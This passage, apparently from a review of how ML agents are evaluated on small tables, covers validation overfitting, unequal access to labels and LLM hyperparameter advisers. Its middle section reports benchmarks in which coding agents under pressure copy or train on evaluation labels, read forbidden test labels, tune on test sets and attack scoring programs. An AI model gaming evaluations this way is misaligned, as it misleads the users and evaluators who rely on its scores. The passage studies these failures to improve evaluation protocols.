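The explorers got these scores by training on the validation rows, which is a different problem from overfitting through repeated validation scores. The experiment therefore shows that the prompt test can catch copied data, but not how well it would catch slower overfitting from scores alone.

### Validation sets of a few hundred rows

In the main experiments, every validation set had at least 5,000 cases. The census table had 50,000 validation rows and the gene-expression table 20,000. If 500 independent candidates all had a true accuracy of 0.82, the best validation score would be about 0.005 too high on 50,000 rows, compared with 0.083 on 200. The census result would therefore be unsurprising even if the agent's strategies had been long and complicated. The attempt to cause overfitting used as few as 200 validation cases, but it was on an image task and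 those agents had the labels. The finding of little overfitting has not been tested for agents that receive only scores on a few hundred rows.

Conventional tuning programs provide some evidence for smaller tables. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, reanalysed runs that each tried 500 random settings on tables of 500, 1,000 or 5,000 rows. They distinguish two effects that "overfitting" can refer to. The first is a validation score that is better than the test score. The second, which they call overtuning, occurs when the search ends with a worse model than one it had earlier ranked best.

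The first effect was large on small tables. According to the fitted model, the final validation AUC for XGBoost on 500 rows with a single 80/20 split was about 0.063 too high. Repeating five-fold cross-validation five times on the same table reduced the excess to about 0.035. Using 5,000 rows with a single split reduced it to about 0.038.

Overtuning was less common. Across a broader collection of tuning studies, about 60 percent of runs had no overtuning, while about 10 percent ended with a model worse than the first one tried. These shares exclude runs in which there was almost nothing to gain from tuning. An inflated validation score is therefore a poor indicator of how much harm the search has done.

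Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, found a similar pattern with agents. The task was to work out which verses of the Quran a person had recited from an error-prone computer transcript. The agents improved their programs on 151 visible recordings, and the researchers scored the results on 107 others. Lower is better:

| Run | Experiments | Error on visible recordings | Error on unseen recordings |
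|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 1 | 12 | 0.044 | 0.080 |
| Claude Code 2 | 7 | 0.098 | 0.153 |
| Claude Code 3 | 8 | 0.066 | 0.131 |
| Codex 1 | 20 | 0.008 | 0.087 |
| Codex 2 | 8 | 0.045 | 0.088 |
| Codex 3 | 22 | 0.008 | 0.079 |

(The unseen errors leave out a component that depended on just two recordings, where one mistake in the second Codex run added 0.5.)

The two longest Codex runs reduced the visible error to about a tenth of the unseen error, yet they did no worse on unseen recordings than the shorter Codex run. Askarbekuly and colleagues call the extra tuning "wasted effort, not poison". An evaluator who looked only at the gap between visible and unseen error would have ranked these two runs last, although one of them had the lowest unseen error of all six runs.

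Score-only feedback can become almost worthless when it is based on very few cases. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark of how fast agents operate a computer, describes a search for 32 tasks, out of 107, that would predict an AI model's score on the full set. A coding agent tried 34 methods and saw only the average error on six models. That error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, while the error on a seventh, held-out model rose from 3.90 to 4.00. There are about 2 × 10²⁷ ways to choose 32 tasks from 107, so it is easy to find a choice that suits six models. The rise could be chance, since only one model was held out, but that model showed no sign of the improvement that the agent saw.

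### Limiting what the agent can learn

The simplest protection is to limit the number of validation queries. A limit helps only a little against ordinary selection, since cutting 500 independent candidates to 50 lowers the inflation from 0.086 to 0.064. It helps much more against the majority-vote attack. An agent can still cross-validate on its own training rows as often as it likes and save its queries for models it might deliver. In a comparison of agents, every method should have the same limit.

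Rounding the scores also helps if the rounding is coarse enough. Blum and Hardt's attack works whenever scores are rounded more finely than about 1/√n, where n is the number of labels. Kaggle rounded to five decimal places when they wrote, which was too fine to prevent the attack. The threshold is about 0.016 for 4,000 labels and 0.07 for 200, but rounding to the nearest 0.07 would hide most real improvements from an agent.

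One-bit feedback can still mislead an agent when the validation set is small. If 50 equally good models arrive in random order, about 4.5 of them on average will set a new best score by chance, counting the first. The agent then builds on changes that didn't improve the model.

One version of Blum and Hardt's ladder avoids most of this by requiring each new model to win by more than one standard error of the difference between the two models' scores. On 200 rows, if the models disagree on 10 percent of them, the new model has to get at least five more rows right. When the stored score is accurate, a model that is no better passes about 16 percent of the time, but a model that is truly two percentage points better passes only about 46 percent of the time. On a table this small, a stricter threshold would also reject more real improvements.

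Reporting a new score only when it beats the previous best by a margin does not prevent overfitting if the agent can submit unlimited models. In *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016), Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues show that a contestant who keeps each feature that raises the score can badly overfit a small ladder leaderboard. They suggest returning a score averaged over random resamples of the rows, which makes tiny gains harder to detect.

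Another option is to make the validation score more reliable, for instance with repeated cross-validation. Schneider and colleagues also found that, when each candidate was scored by AUC on a single 80/20 split, drawing a new split for each candidate gave slightly better final models than reusing the same one. This conflicts with AIRA_2's argument for a common split. A likely reason is that a search with changing splits can't adapt to the quirks of one validation set. It is still better to compare two finished models on the same rows.

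None of these measures replaces a final holdout. But if developers see the holdout score, change the agent and run it again, they are starting to use the holdout as a validation set, and its score can become less reliable.

Publishing the number of queries and the gap between the validation and test scores is also useful. *FML-bench* (2026) defines a signed gap as the improvement on validation data minus the improvement on test data, so a positive value suggests overfitting. On small tables, the gap from one run is weak evidence. With 200 rows in each set and an accuracy of 0.80, the gap has a standard error of 0.04 even if the agent used neither set to select the model, so an evaluator has to average it over several splits before drawing strong conclusions from it.

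## Unequal access to labels: clinical tables and exposed evaluation files

Limits on validation feedback make a comparison fair only if they are the same for every method. Two methods given the same table can still use its labels in very different ways. A method may train on a row's label or use it for tuning, to choose between models, settings or stopping points. Alternatively, someone else may hold the label and return only a score.

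Suppose a bank gives a pretrained model and an agent the same file of 800 labelled customers and keeps another 200 as the holdout. The pretrained model needs no tuning, so it trains on the whole file. The agent's program divides the file, shows the language model 650 of the labels and returns only scores on the rest:

| Use of the 800 labels | Pretrained model | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trains on | 800 | 500 |
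| Tunes on, with the labels in view | 0 | 150 |
| Receives only a score | 0 | 150 |

A paper could truthfully report that both methods had the same data.

Training can extract far more information from labels than tuning does. Picking the best of ten finished models extracts at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, from the validation labels, while a flexible model trained on the same 150 rows can memorise every label. Some steps are easy to misclassify. Deciding when to stop adding trees is tuning, but replacing the name of each bank branch with the share of its customers who defaulted is training, even though it happens before any model is fitted, because it puts label information into the features.

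### Small clinical tables with a pretrained rival

DoctorAgents is a group of language-model agents that write a prediction program for clinical records, run it, criticise the result and revise the code. A variant, DoctorAgents-DS, has separate agents for preparing the data and building the model. In *DoctorAgents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested both against several rivals, including TabPFN, a neural network pretrained for small tables that needs very little tuning. All the agents used GPT-5.

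Three of the four tasks use records from MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital patients. The fourth asks which patients with rheumatoid arthritis will respond to a type of drug. The team divided each table into five folds and used each fold once as the holdout. These are the means and standard deviations across the folds:

| Task | Patients | Positive cases | TabPFN | DoctorAgents | DoctorAgents-DS |
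|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care | 4,763 | 13.2% | 0.509 ± 0.034 | 0.482 ± 0.051 | 0.520 ± 0.076 |
| Readmission within seven days | 6,891 | 8.7% | 0.163 ± 0.039 | 0.190 ± 0.017 | 0.212 ± 0.047 |
| Stay of more than three days | 7,975 | 39.2% | 0.688 ± 0.022 | 0.696 ± 0.028 | 0.704 ± 0.019 |
| Response to arthritis drug | 105 | 50.4% | 0.539 ± 0.163 | 0.505 ± 0.060 | 0.577 ± 0.088 |

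The arthritis scores are AUCs. The others are areas under the precision–recall curve, where guessing scores about the share of positive cases.

DoctorAgents-DS has the highest mean on every task, but its leads over TabPFN are small relative to the uncertainty from using only five folds. If the two methods' scores were independent, the leads would be 0.3, 1.8, 1.2 and 0.5 standard errors, in the order of the table. Both methods made predictions for the same patients, so a fold-by-fold comparison might be more precise, but the paper reports only means and standard deviations. The agents' standard deviations also include variation between runs.

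### Who trained on how many patients

In each fold, TabPFN trained on the whole development portion, the four-fifths of patients outside the holdout. The agents divided the same portion into a training set, a validation set and an "internal test" set. DoctorAgents used the validation scores to guide its revisions and the internal test scores to choose the final program, so the internal test set served as a second tuning set.

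Wang and colleagues don't state the fractions, but an example log from the arthritis task gives them away. It mentions 58 training patients, and a development portion of the 105 patients has 84. The remaining 26 would make two sets of 13. The validation AUCs in the log support this, because all of them are whole or half multiples of 1/42, as they would be with seven patients in one class and six in the other. So the split was roughly 70/15/15:

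| Use of the 105 patients in one fold | TabPFN | DoctorAgents |
|---|---|---|
| Trains on, during the search | 84 | 58 |
| Tunes on | 0 | 26 |
| Receives only a final score | 21 | 21 |

The agents may have recovered some of the lost training rows, because they were instructed to refit the best model on the training and validation sets together before computing the internal test score. That would increase the number of training patients from 58 to 71. The paper doesn't report a refit on all 84 before the final scoring. If there wasn't one, the remaining 13 patients in each fold were used only to choose between programs.

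The effect is easier to see with round numbers. Take a table of 500 patients, so that each development portion has 400, and suppose that a given type of model reaches an accuracy of 0.85 − 1/√n when it trains on n rows. (The curve is invented, but real learning curves often flatten in a similar way.)

| Rows used to fit the final model | Number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Training set only | 280 | 0.790 |
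| Training and validation sets | 340 | 0.796 |
| Whole development portion | 400 | 0.800 |

A method allowed to fit on all the data gains 0.010 over the same method restricted to the training set, or 0.004 if the restricted version gets the partial refit. The same curve implies that fitting on 84 arthritis patients would gain 0.022 over fitting on 58, so the restriction is a greater disadvantage on smaller tables.

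This handicap is smaller than the noise in most small comparisons. If two models disagree on 10 percent of the 500 patients, the standard error of the difference is about 0.014, even after all five folds. But noise can favor either method, while the handicap affects the same method in every fold, so running the experiment again wouldn't remove it.

The asymmetry favours TabPFN, so it can't explain why DoctorAgents-DS did better. It could partly explain why the plain version of DoctorAgents did worse than TabPFN on the mortality and arthritis tasks.

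Another difference favored the agents. TabPFN can't take a series of measurements over time as input, so the team gave it only the last recorded value of each variable, while the agents had the full histories. In the readmission task, the most influential features that DoctorAgents-DS built include the number of heart-rate measurements in the six hours before discharge and the trend in breathing rate, neither of which was available to TabPFN. These features may well improve predictions more than a few extra training rows would. Running TabPFN on the features that the agents built would have separated the two effects with little extra work.

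### What 13 validation patients can contribute

The agents had fewer rows for training because they used some for tuning, and the tuning probably helped little on the arthritis task. With 13 patients and a true AUC of 0.58, the Hanley–McNeil formula gives a standard error of about 0.16. In the logged example, DoctorAgents-DS went through twelve versions of its program, whose validation AUCs ranged from 0.238 to 0.905, with a mean of 0.58 and a standard deviation of 0.16.

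So the whole spread could be noise. The versions did differ, however, and at least one was nearly useless because the agents had discarded too many features. All twelve were also tested on the same 13 patients, so they should have shared some of the noise. Still, a jump from 0.571 to 0.905 between two versions is weak evidence of which one would do better on new patients. The average holdout AUC for the task was 0.577.

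The agents still treat these jumps as evidence. In their notes, they attribute each rise or fall to particular code changes, and later revisions build on those notes. A person might have made the same mistake, but could also have switched to repeated cross-validation on the 71 training and validation patients. The agents' planning step had recommended repeated cross-validation, and some versions used it for a first round of selection before turning to the 13 patients.

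### Equal rows for fitting, or equal rows in total

An evaluator could make this comparison fair in two ways, and they answer different questions.

One option is to fit both methods on the same rows. With a development portion of 400 rows, TabPFN and the agent's final model would each get 280. This suits a researcher who wants to know which method builds the better model from a given training set. But the agent could still use the other 120 labels for tuning, while TabPFN would leave them unused, so the agent would have more labelled data in total.

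The other rule is to give each method all 400 labelled rows without restricting how it uses them. This is the better rule for anyone choosing a method, because it is closer to the position of a hospital, which has a fixed number of patients with known outcomes and doesn't care how a method divides them. If TabPFN can do without a validation set, that is an advantage on a small table, and setting aside 120 rows for validation would hide it.

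The comparison is fair only if the agent can use every row. A protocol that makes the agent set aside 60 rows and never lets it train on them is therefore unfair. The agent should be able to choose its program on part of the data and then refit it on all 400 rows. The same question arises for TabICLv2, another pretrained model for tables, when an evaluator refits it on training and validation rows together.

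A full refit on all 400 rows leaves none for validation. A program that uses validation rows to decide when to stop adding trees therefore needs a fixed number of trees instead, and the agent has no unseen rows on which to notice that the refit went wrong. Settings that suited 280 rows may also be slightly too cautious for 400. These problems seem minor on most small tables compared with losing 30 percent of the training data. An evaluator can check by scoring both methods at 280 rows and again at 400, which would show how much of the gap comes from the number of rows and how much from the methods.

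The agents in this study had unequal instructions as well as unequal access to labels. ERA, a rival agent that searches over programs, was told not to use XGBoost or LightGBM, to build at most 50 trees and to finish within 60 seconds. The prompts for DoctorAgents contain no such limits on the models, and the logs show it trying the kind of boosted trees that both libraries build.

### When the answers are in the file

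DoctorAgents' programs load the training, validation and internal test sets with their labels. Only the prompt restricts which labels the agents may use to develop the features and the model, which works if the agents obey it. In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) tested what coding agents do when they can access the evaluation labels and a user keeps asking for a higher score.

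The first experiment was a pilot on 1,000 rows of US census data, where the task is to predict whether a person has a high income. The agent got 600 labeled training rows and 200 labeled "public" evaluation rows, while another 200 rows stayed hidden. In each round the agent wrote a program, and the user reported its accuracy on the public rows, mentioned a target of 95 percent and asked for an improvement. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each had five runs of up to ten rounds.

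All ten runs reached a perfect public score, but accuracy on the hidden rows averaged about 81 percent. Picking the best of 50 candidates on 200 rows would add only about 6 points, far less than this 19-point gap. The agents had used the public labels to produce their predictions. On average, GPT-5.4 first used them in round 1.4 and Claude in round 3.6, after several attempts without them.

Every run had the maximum public score, so the score was no longer useful for comparing the two agents. The agents probably could not reach the 95 percent target honestly, so they had to either disappoint the user or use the answers.

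The main study, AgentPressureBench, has 34 tasks from Kaggle and similar sources: 10 with tables, 12 with text and 12 with images. Several of the tables are small. The Titanic passenger data has 801 training rows, 45 public rows and 45 hidden rows. For nomad2018, the table of transparent materials, the 240 rows that MLE-bench holds out were split evenly into public and hidden rows. Thirteen models each ran three times on every task, for 1,326 runs of up to 30 rounds. After every round, a simulated user demanded a better public score, by default in impatient language with several exclamation marks.

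Agents exploited the public labels in 403 of these runs, or 30 percent, and at least once on every task. (One version of the paper gives 403 in its abstract and results but 462 in its conclusion. The lower number is almost certainly right. The abstract of *Chasing the Public Score* in the 2026 ICML listing repeats it, and so does Chen and colleagues' project page. The rates for the GPT and Claude models also account for about 388 runs, which leaves 15 for the DeepSeek and Llama models that rarely did it.)

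GPT-5.4 exploited the labels in 97.1 percent of its runs, Claude Opus 4.6 in 64.7 percent, and Llama 3.3 70B in none. After five rounds, the rank correlation between a model's hidden performance and its rate of exploitation was 0.77. This figure is rough because it comes from 13 models in four families, but it suggests that evaluators can't rely on better models not to exploit the labels. A leaderboard based on the public score would mostly have shown which agents used the labels.

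### Copying labels and training on them

In 53 percent of the exploitative rounds, the agent's program copied the public labels directly into its predictions, and in 47 percent it trained on them, with some programs doing both. GPT models mostly copied the labels, and Claude models mostly trained on them.

A hidden holdout exposes copying, because the program has no answers to copy there. In one image task, a run scored 1.00 on the public set and 0.00 on the hidden set. Training on the public rows is harder to detect because it can improve the model itself, as it seems to have done in the flight-delay runs that doubled their training data with evaluation rows. A high hidden score therefore doesn't prove that a run used only the same labels as the runs it is compared with. In AgentPressureBench, the public set is usually too small to improve the model this way. On the Titanic task, for example,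 it would add less than 6 percent to the training data.

One could reasonably object to calling any of this exploitation. The default prompt told the agents that the public file contained labels and asked them to improve the score "while respecting the task contract", but it didn't say that the labels were off limits. An agent could take them for extra training data, and a sensible data scientist might want to use them on a small table. Copying them into the predictions is harder to defend, because it doesn't improve the model.

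Even the researchers were inconsistent about whether tuning on the public rows was allowed. In the pilot, the instructions for the judging model permitted it. The later analysis of the benchmark counted it as exploitation, though it appeared in only about 10 percent of the exploitative rounds. The lack of a clear rule is a problem for comparisons because one agent may train on 801 Titanic passengers and another on 846, under different readings of the prompt.

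### Adding a rule to the prompt

Chen and colleagues then varied the prompts on three tasks, one of each type, with one run for each of four models. That makes 12 runs per setting:

| Setting | Runs that exploited the labels | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Default prompt | 12 of 12 | 100% |
| Told to treat the labels as a held-out test set | 9 of 12 | 75% |
| Told not to use the labels for training, tuning, calibration or prediction | 1 of 12 | 8.3% |

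The explicit rule made a large difference. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 considered using the public answers, but then reread the instruction and went back to ordinary methods. Its public score was 0.97 instead of 1.00, and its hidden score was 0.97 either way. The vaguer wording helped much less, so a benchmark that relies on instructions should explicitly list every forbidden use.

The 8.3 percent rate comes from one run in twelve, and its 95 percent confidence interval extends from 0.2 to 38 percent. Even if the true rate is 8.3 percent, an evaluator who makes ten runs has a 58 percent chance of getting at least one that breaks the rule. If that happens and the evaluator keeps the run with the best public score, that run will very likely be one that broke the rule.

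The tone of the user's messages also mattered. By round five, the agent had exploited the labels in 3 of 12 runs with polite encouragement, 9 of 12 with the default impatient messages, and 5 of 12 when the user swore at it. Chance could easily produce the difference between the last two. Performance on hidden data was best with polite encouragement and worst with swearing. Two laboratories could therefore test the same agent on the same files and get different results because one wrote more demanding prompts.

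*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gives less reason to trust instructions. It tested seven models on three kinds of synthetic table, each with a shortcut that raised the visible test score but not the score on hidden data. The file contained the test labels, but every prompt prohibited using them except through a supplied scoring program. In half the runs, an additional rule warned against data leakage and similar shortcuts.

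Models used as judges found cheating in 60.2 percent of the runs without the extra rule and 54.0 percent of those with it. GPT-5.4's rate fell most, from 62 to 38 percent, while Claude Opus 4.6's fell only from 79 to 73. Asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they logged it made no difference.

These rates aren't directly comparable with the 8.3 percent. In two of the three kinds of table, agents could exploit a shortcut in the data, such as near-copies of test rows among the training rows, without reading a test label. The third kind, whose labels were coin flips, is more comparable. No model could beat 50 percent on it without the test labels, and Prasad and colleagues report that agents frequently read them to compare candidate models, although every prompt forbade it. The judges didn't count this as cheating unless the submitted program contained the leak, so the published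 16.3 percent for that task understates how often agents broke the rule about labels.

Cheating was most common on the smallest tables, at 71 percent with 100 rows and 48 percent with 100,000. Part of the higher rate on small tables may be ordinary overfitting. A table of 100 rows has only 20 test rows, and the best of 50 independent sets of guesses would get about 75 percent of them right. The judges could label an overfitted run as cheating because of the gap between its visible and hidden scores, even if its code was clean.

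### Scores without labels

Instructing an agent not to use a label makes it less likely to do so, but removing the label from its files prevents the agent from simply reading it. In *AIRA_2* and the one-bit experiment of Bertran and colleagues, the evaluator kept the labels and computed the scores. *ScienceClaw* (2026), a benchmark of scientific agents, also keeps its hidden labels inside the evaluator and out of the agent's working folder.

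An agent that can edit the scoring program can inflate its score even if the labels are hidden. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) ran scripted attacks on three tasks, one of which used a table of credit risks. When they protected only the labels or only the scoring program, attacks on the unprotected one succeeded every time. When they protected both, no attacks succeeded. The combined protection added about 2 percent to the running time when the agent wasn't attacking.

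An interface can still reveal information about the test labels through its scores. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that trained legitimate models for detecting network intrusions, then called the scoring service 128 times to choose their decision thresholds. The agent never saw a test label, but it tuned the thresholds on the test set. The evaluator needed either a separate final holdout or a limit on calls that was hard to evade. For one of its tasks, *ScienceClaw* counts queries from signed receipts and does not assume compliance when receipts are missing.

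Inputs can also reveal labels. If an agent sees all the rows it must predict, and the rows follow one another in time, a later row's input may contain the answer to an earlier one. *ScienceClaw* therefore spaces the rows of some forecasting tasks at least five or six days apart. The same leak could occur in a clinical table if a patient's next visit recorded the outcome the agent had to predict for the previous one.

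Even when an interface withholds the validation labels from the agent, the final model can train on every labelled row if the evaluator does the refit. The agent delivers a training program with all its settings fixed. After the agent finishes, the evaluator runs that program on the training and validation rows together and scores the resulting model on the holdout. With the 400 patients above, the agent would see 280 labels, or 340 with a single validation set of 60. The final model would still learn from all 400, as TabPFN does.

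Methods have equal access to labels only if they all get the same development rows, the same option of a final refit and the same feedback from the evaluator, including the number of scores during development and any information about which rows they got wrong. A method may leave some of this unused, as TabPFN does with the scores. Showing one agent its individual mistakes on the validation set effectively gives it the validation labels.

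An interface offers less protection on the census and Titanic tables, because anyone can download those with their labels.

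## An LLM adviser against classical search: equal budgets and starting points

Methods with equal access to labels can still differ in how many models they may try and where they start. Both differences matter when testing the common claim that language models need very few attempts to find good hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, such as the number of trees in a random forest. In *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?*, Rodrigues, Vas and colleagues (2026) tested this claim on eight tables and found that most of the language models' apparent advantage came from the starting point.

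### A language model that only suggests settings

The adviser, LLM-OptFlow, is much simpler than an agent that writes code. At each step, a program sends the language model (Claude Haiku in the main experiment) a description of the dataset, the best configuration so far with its score, and the history of attempts. The model replies with one new configuration and a short reason. The adviser doesn't inspect the rows, build features or run anything, so the results provide little evidence about the coding agents in the earlier comparisons.

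The main baselines were three classical search methods. Random search samples configurations without using earlier results. The tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) uses earlier scores to propose settings similar to those that did well. Gaussian-process optimisation does much the same with a different statistical model. All three searched the same space as the adviser, which covered logistic regression, random forests, gradient boosting and support vector machines, each with standard ranges for its settings.

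The eight datasets are standard classification benchmarks. For each one, the researchers made five random 70/30 splits into training and holdout rows, one per seed. Every method searched for the configuration with the highest three-fold cross-validation accuracy on the training rows. The adviser had 12 evaluations and the classical methods had 40. The researchers then scored each method's best configuration on the holdout rows. Eight datasets with five seeds give 40 dataset-seed units, and the paired tests compare two methods within each unit.

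### Where the five-point lead came from

These are the average cross-validation accuracies of the best configuration found so far. The last column follows from the published differences between the adviser and a version of random search that starts from the adviser's default:

| Evaluations | Random search | TPE | Adviser | Random search with the default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.7 | 86.7 | 88.7 | 88.7 |
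| 2 | 85.9 | 87.2 | 88.9 | 88.7 |
| 5 | 88.2 | 88.7 | 89.0 | 89.1 |
| 12 | 89.2 | 89.5 | 89.1 | 89.5 |
| 40 | 90.0 | 90.1 | | |

After one evaluation, the adviser leads random search by five points because of its starting configuration. The program always begins with the same hand-chosen random forest, with 100 trees and a maximum depth of 16, and scores it before first calling the language model. Replacing Haiku with any of six other language models therefore left the first score at 88.7. TPE, which didn't start from this configuration, needed five evaluations to reach the same score.

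The adviser's own proposals added 0.40 points over the remaining 11 evaluations (95 percent interval 0.22 to 0.62). Rodrigues and colleagues call this a real but small effect, but even that is generous. A best-so-far score can't fall, so any set of proposals would gain zero or more, which makes a test against zero too easy to pass. Random search is a better baseline, and it gained about 0.8 points from the same default in the same number of evaluations.

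On the holdout, the adviser's final configurations scored 0.01 points below the default, with an interval from −0.22 to 0.19.

Random search can easily include the default because its draws don't depend on earlier results. Its score at any point is the higher of the default's score and the best score among the draws so far. With this change, the adviser leads by 0.20 points after two evaluations, trails by 0.09 after five (well within the noise) and trails by 0.37 after twelve. The same control is only approximate for TPE, because knowing the default's score would have changed its later proposals.

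Rodrigues and colleagues conclude that users should start classical search from a sensible default and do without the language model. Their evidence supports this well for Haiku but less well for stronger models. In a panel of seven models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 89.6 with its first proposal and 89.9 after twelve. Random search with the default reached 88.7 and 89.5 at about the same points. Without the default, it needed 40 evaluations to reach 90.0. Rodrigues and colleagues report the shared-default comparison only for Haiku, so nobody has tested whether Sonnet's lead is larger than chance would produce. Most of Sonnet's advantage over Haiku on the holdout comes from a single dataset.

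### One dataset out of eight

That dataset is vehicle, which has four classes. On its holdout, the default scored 73.5 percent, the adviser 73.3 and random search 82.4. Haiku kept proposing configurations close to ones it had already tried, and extending its search to 40 evaluations brought no improvement. Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.7-max found the better region and scored 82.0. GPT-5-chat scored only 75.1, so model strength alone doesn't explain the result.

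Here is TPE's holdout lead over the adviser on each dataset, in percentage points:

| Dataset | TPE's lead |
|---|---|
| vehicle | 8.1 |
| credit-g | 0.5 |
| spambase | 0.4 |
| ionosphere | 0.2 |
| phoneme | 0.2 |
| hypothyroid | 0.1 |
| satimage | 0.0 |
| churn | about 0 |

The lead averages 1.18 points over eight datasets (p = 0.015), but about 1.0 of that comes from an 8.1-point lead on the vehicle dataset. Without vehicle, the average lead falls to 0.20 and is not significant (interval −0.01 to 0.43). TPE also had 40 evaluations here and the adviser had 12, so neither average comes from a comparison at equal budgets.

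The average lead of 1.18 doesn't describe any of the eight tables, because the choice of method matters a great deal on vehicle and hardly at all on the other seven. One case in eight is very weak evidence of how common tables like vehicle are. The 95 percent interval for their share runs from 0.3 to 53 percent.

The p-value of 0.015 is misleading if the claim is about new datasets, because it treats the 40 units as independent. Suppose the true lead varies between datasets with variance B, and the measured lead varies between seeds on one dataset with variance W. With D datasets and S seeds on each,

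variance of the average lead = B/D + W/(D·S).

More seeds shrink only the second term. Five seeds on vehicle establish that TPE beats this adviser on vehicle, but they contain no information about a ninth table. (They aren't fully independent even for vehicle, because the five splits reuse the same rows.)

We can roughly test the broader claim by treating each dataset's average as one observation. The eight leads have a standard deviation of 2.8 points, so their mean has a standard error of 1.0, and a t-test with seven degrees of freedom gives p ≈ 0.27. A t-test isn't ideal for eight values with one extreme outlier, but it uses the right number of observations. Running 50 seeds per dataset instead of five would barely change the result.

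The pooled average would also be unstable if someone repeated the study on other tables. If exactly one table in eight behaves like vehicle, a new sample of eight has a 34 percent chance of containing none and a 26 percent chance of containing two or more. The average lead would be about 0.2 points in the first case and at least 2.2 in the second. Readers can see this problem because Rodrigues and colleagues report the result with and without vehicle, whereas many papers print only the average.

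### Agents that write the search space

Sergazinov, Chistyakov and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Search Spaces for Tabular Machine Learning*, gave a language model more freedom, but not control of the whole search. They divided five existing types of tabular model into parts, such as preprocessing, architecture and training. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 then wrote alternative code for the parts, with up to 64 alternatives each for regression and classification. The agent did this once per model type and never saw the datasets. Afterwards, TPE searched the alternatives and the ordinary settings together on each dataset.

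The team tested the method on 45 datasets with between 768 and 1.2 million rows. On the smaller ones, the original and enlarged search spaces each got 200 trials. The average gain was 0.6 percent, but it depended heavily on the type of model. These are the gains on the 18 datasets the team classed as small, the largest of which has 32,769 rows:

| Model | Regression | Classification |
|---|---|---|
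| MLP, a plain neural network | +3.7% | +2.1% |
| LightGBM, boosted trees | +2.1% | +1.2% |
| TabM, a neural ensemble | +1.8% | −0.2% |
| RealMLP, a neural network with carefully chosen defaults | +0.3% | 0.0% |
| TabICLv2, a pretrained model | +0.1% | +0.4% |

The gains are smallest for the two models that were already in good shape, one through its defaults and the other through pretraining. As in the adviser study, a good starting point leaves less for the language model to add. (The two columns aren't directly comparable. Regression gains are reductions in error, while most classification gains are increases in AUC relative to the AUC itself.)

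The agent's results also vary between runs. The team repeated the generation step for MLP five times each with Claude and Codex. All ten new search spaces beat the original, with average gains of 0.78 percent for Claude and 0.97 percent for Codex. The space used in the main experiments gained 1.28 percent, so someone who repeats the procedure should probably expect a slightly smaller gain.

Sergazinov and colleagues fitted TabICLv2 on the training and validation rows together, because it needs no validation rows to decide when to stop training. They fitted the other models on the training rows only. This helps both the original and enlarged versions of TabICLv2 against the other models, but doesn't bias the comparison between the two versions. Tuning does affect that comparison, because the original ran without any while the enlarged version had 100 trials. The claim that the gains need no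 extra tuning therefore holds for the other four models but not for TabICLv2.

The protocol also determines whether the best result beats AutoGluon. An ensemble built from the enlarged RealMLP space does worse than AutoGluon on the 45 datasets, where each configuration is trained once, but better on the TabArena benchmark, where each configuration is an average of eight models. AutoGluon uses this kind of averaging internally on both.

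### Agents that edit the training code

Sergazinov and colleagues also gave the agent full control. Starting from the MLP code, it made 50 successive edits on each of four datasets, keeping only those that improved the validation score. It could change almost anything, but it had to deliver a single network of the same type. The agent was 0.1 percent worse on average than 50 trials of TPE on the original settings. It was behind on three datasets and ahead on one, mostly by small margins.

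Each agent run cost $20 to $50, so the team made only one per dataset, which leaves the result too uncertain to show that either method is better. In the same comparison, the enlarged search space beats TPE on the original settings by an average of 1.3 percent, but nearly two thirds of that gain comes from house prices, one of the four datasets.

Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, ran a larger test of code editing on a different kind of task, tuning a small language model. Every method began from the same configuration and had 24 hours of training time, in trials of five minutes each. The score is in bits per byte, and lower is better:

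| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B chooses values for 14 settings | 0.9904 |
| Qwen3.5 27B edits the training code | 0.9814 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 edits the training code | 0.9770 |
| TPE chooses values for the same 14 settings | 0.9768 |

Letting Qwen edit the code closed about two thirds of its gap to TPE, and using Opus closed nearly all the rest. The original paper concluded that code editing narrows the gap without closing it, but with three seeds per method, a difference of 0.0002 is too small to show whether a gap remains. The team has since extended the comparison to five to eight seeds, and Opus now ties with TPE, averaging 0.9753 against 0.9755.

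The best method tested was a hybrid called Centaur. A classical optimiser ran the search, and the language model could override its proposal in 30 percent of the trials. Centaur scored 0.9739 with Opus 4.6. As with the enlarged search spaces, the language model supplies ideas and a classical method keeps track of what has worked.

The strongest evidence that freedom to write code matters comes from *Automating ML for Science*. On six of its problems, Claude Opus 4.6 also made a run in which it could only search over the existing settings, with the same hardware and the same 12 hours:

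| Problem | Average gain with free editing | Gain with settings only |
|---|---|---|
| ATAT | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| DART-Eval | 6.1% | 2.7% |
| TIDMAD | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| CheMixHub | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| Mars-Bench | 45.9% | 4.3% |
| PFDelta | 47.9% | 4.6% |

The difference on ATAT is within the usual variation between runs, but the other five differences are far too large to result from having only one restricted run per problem. On Mars-Bench, the agent replaced the image detector with a better one, which no search over the old detector's settings could have done. Such replacements are probably less valuable on a small table, where standard models already do well, but an adviser limited to settings can't find them.

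### Evaluations, processor time, wall-clock time and money

These studies equalised different things. Rodrigues and colleagues counted evaluations, Ferreira and colleagues counted training time, and *Automating ML for Science* used hours on the clock. Each choice favours some methods:

| Budget | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Evaluations | How long each one takes, and the cost of proposing it |
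| Processor time | The language model's computation, if it runs on another company's machines |
| Wall-clock time | How many machines are working at once |
| Money | Nothing that has a price, but prices change |

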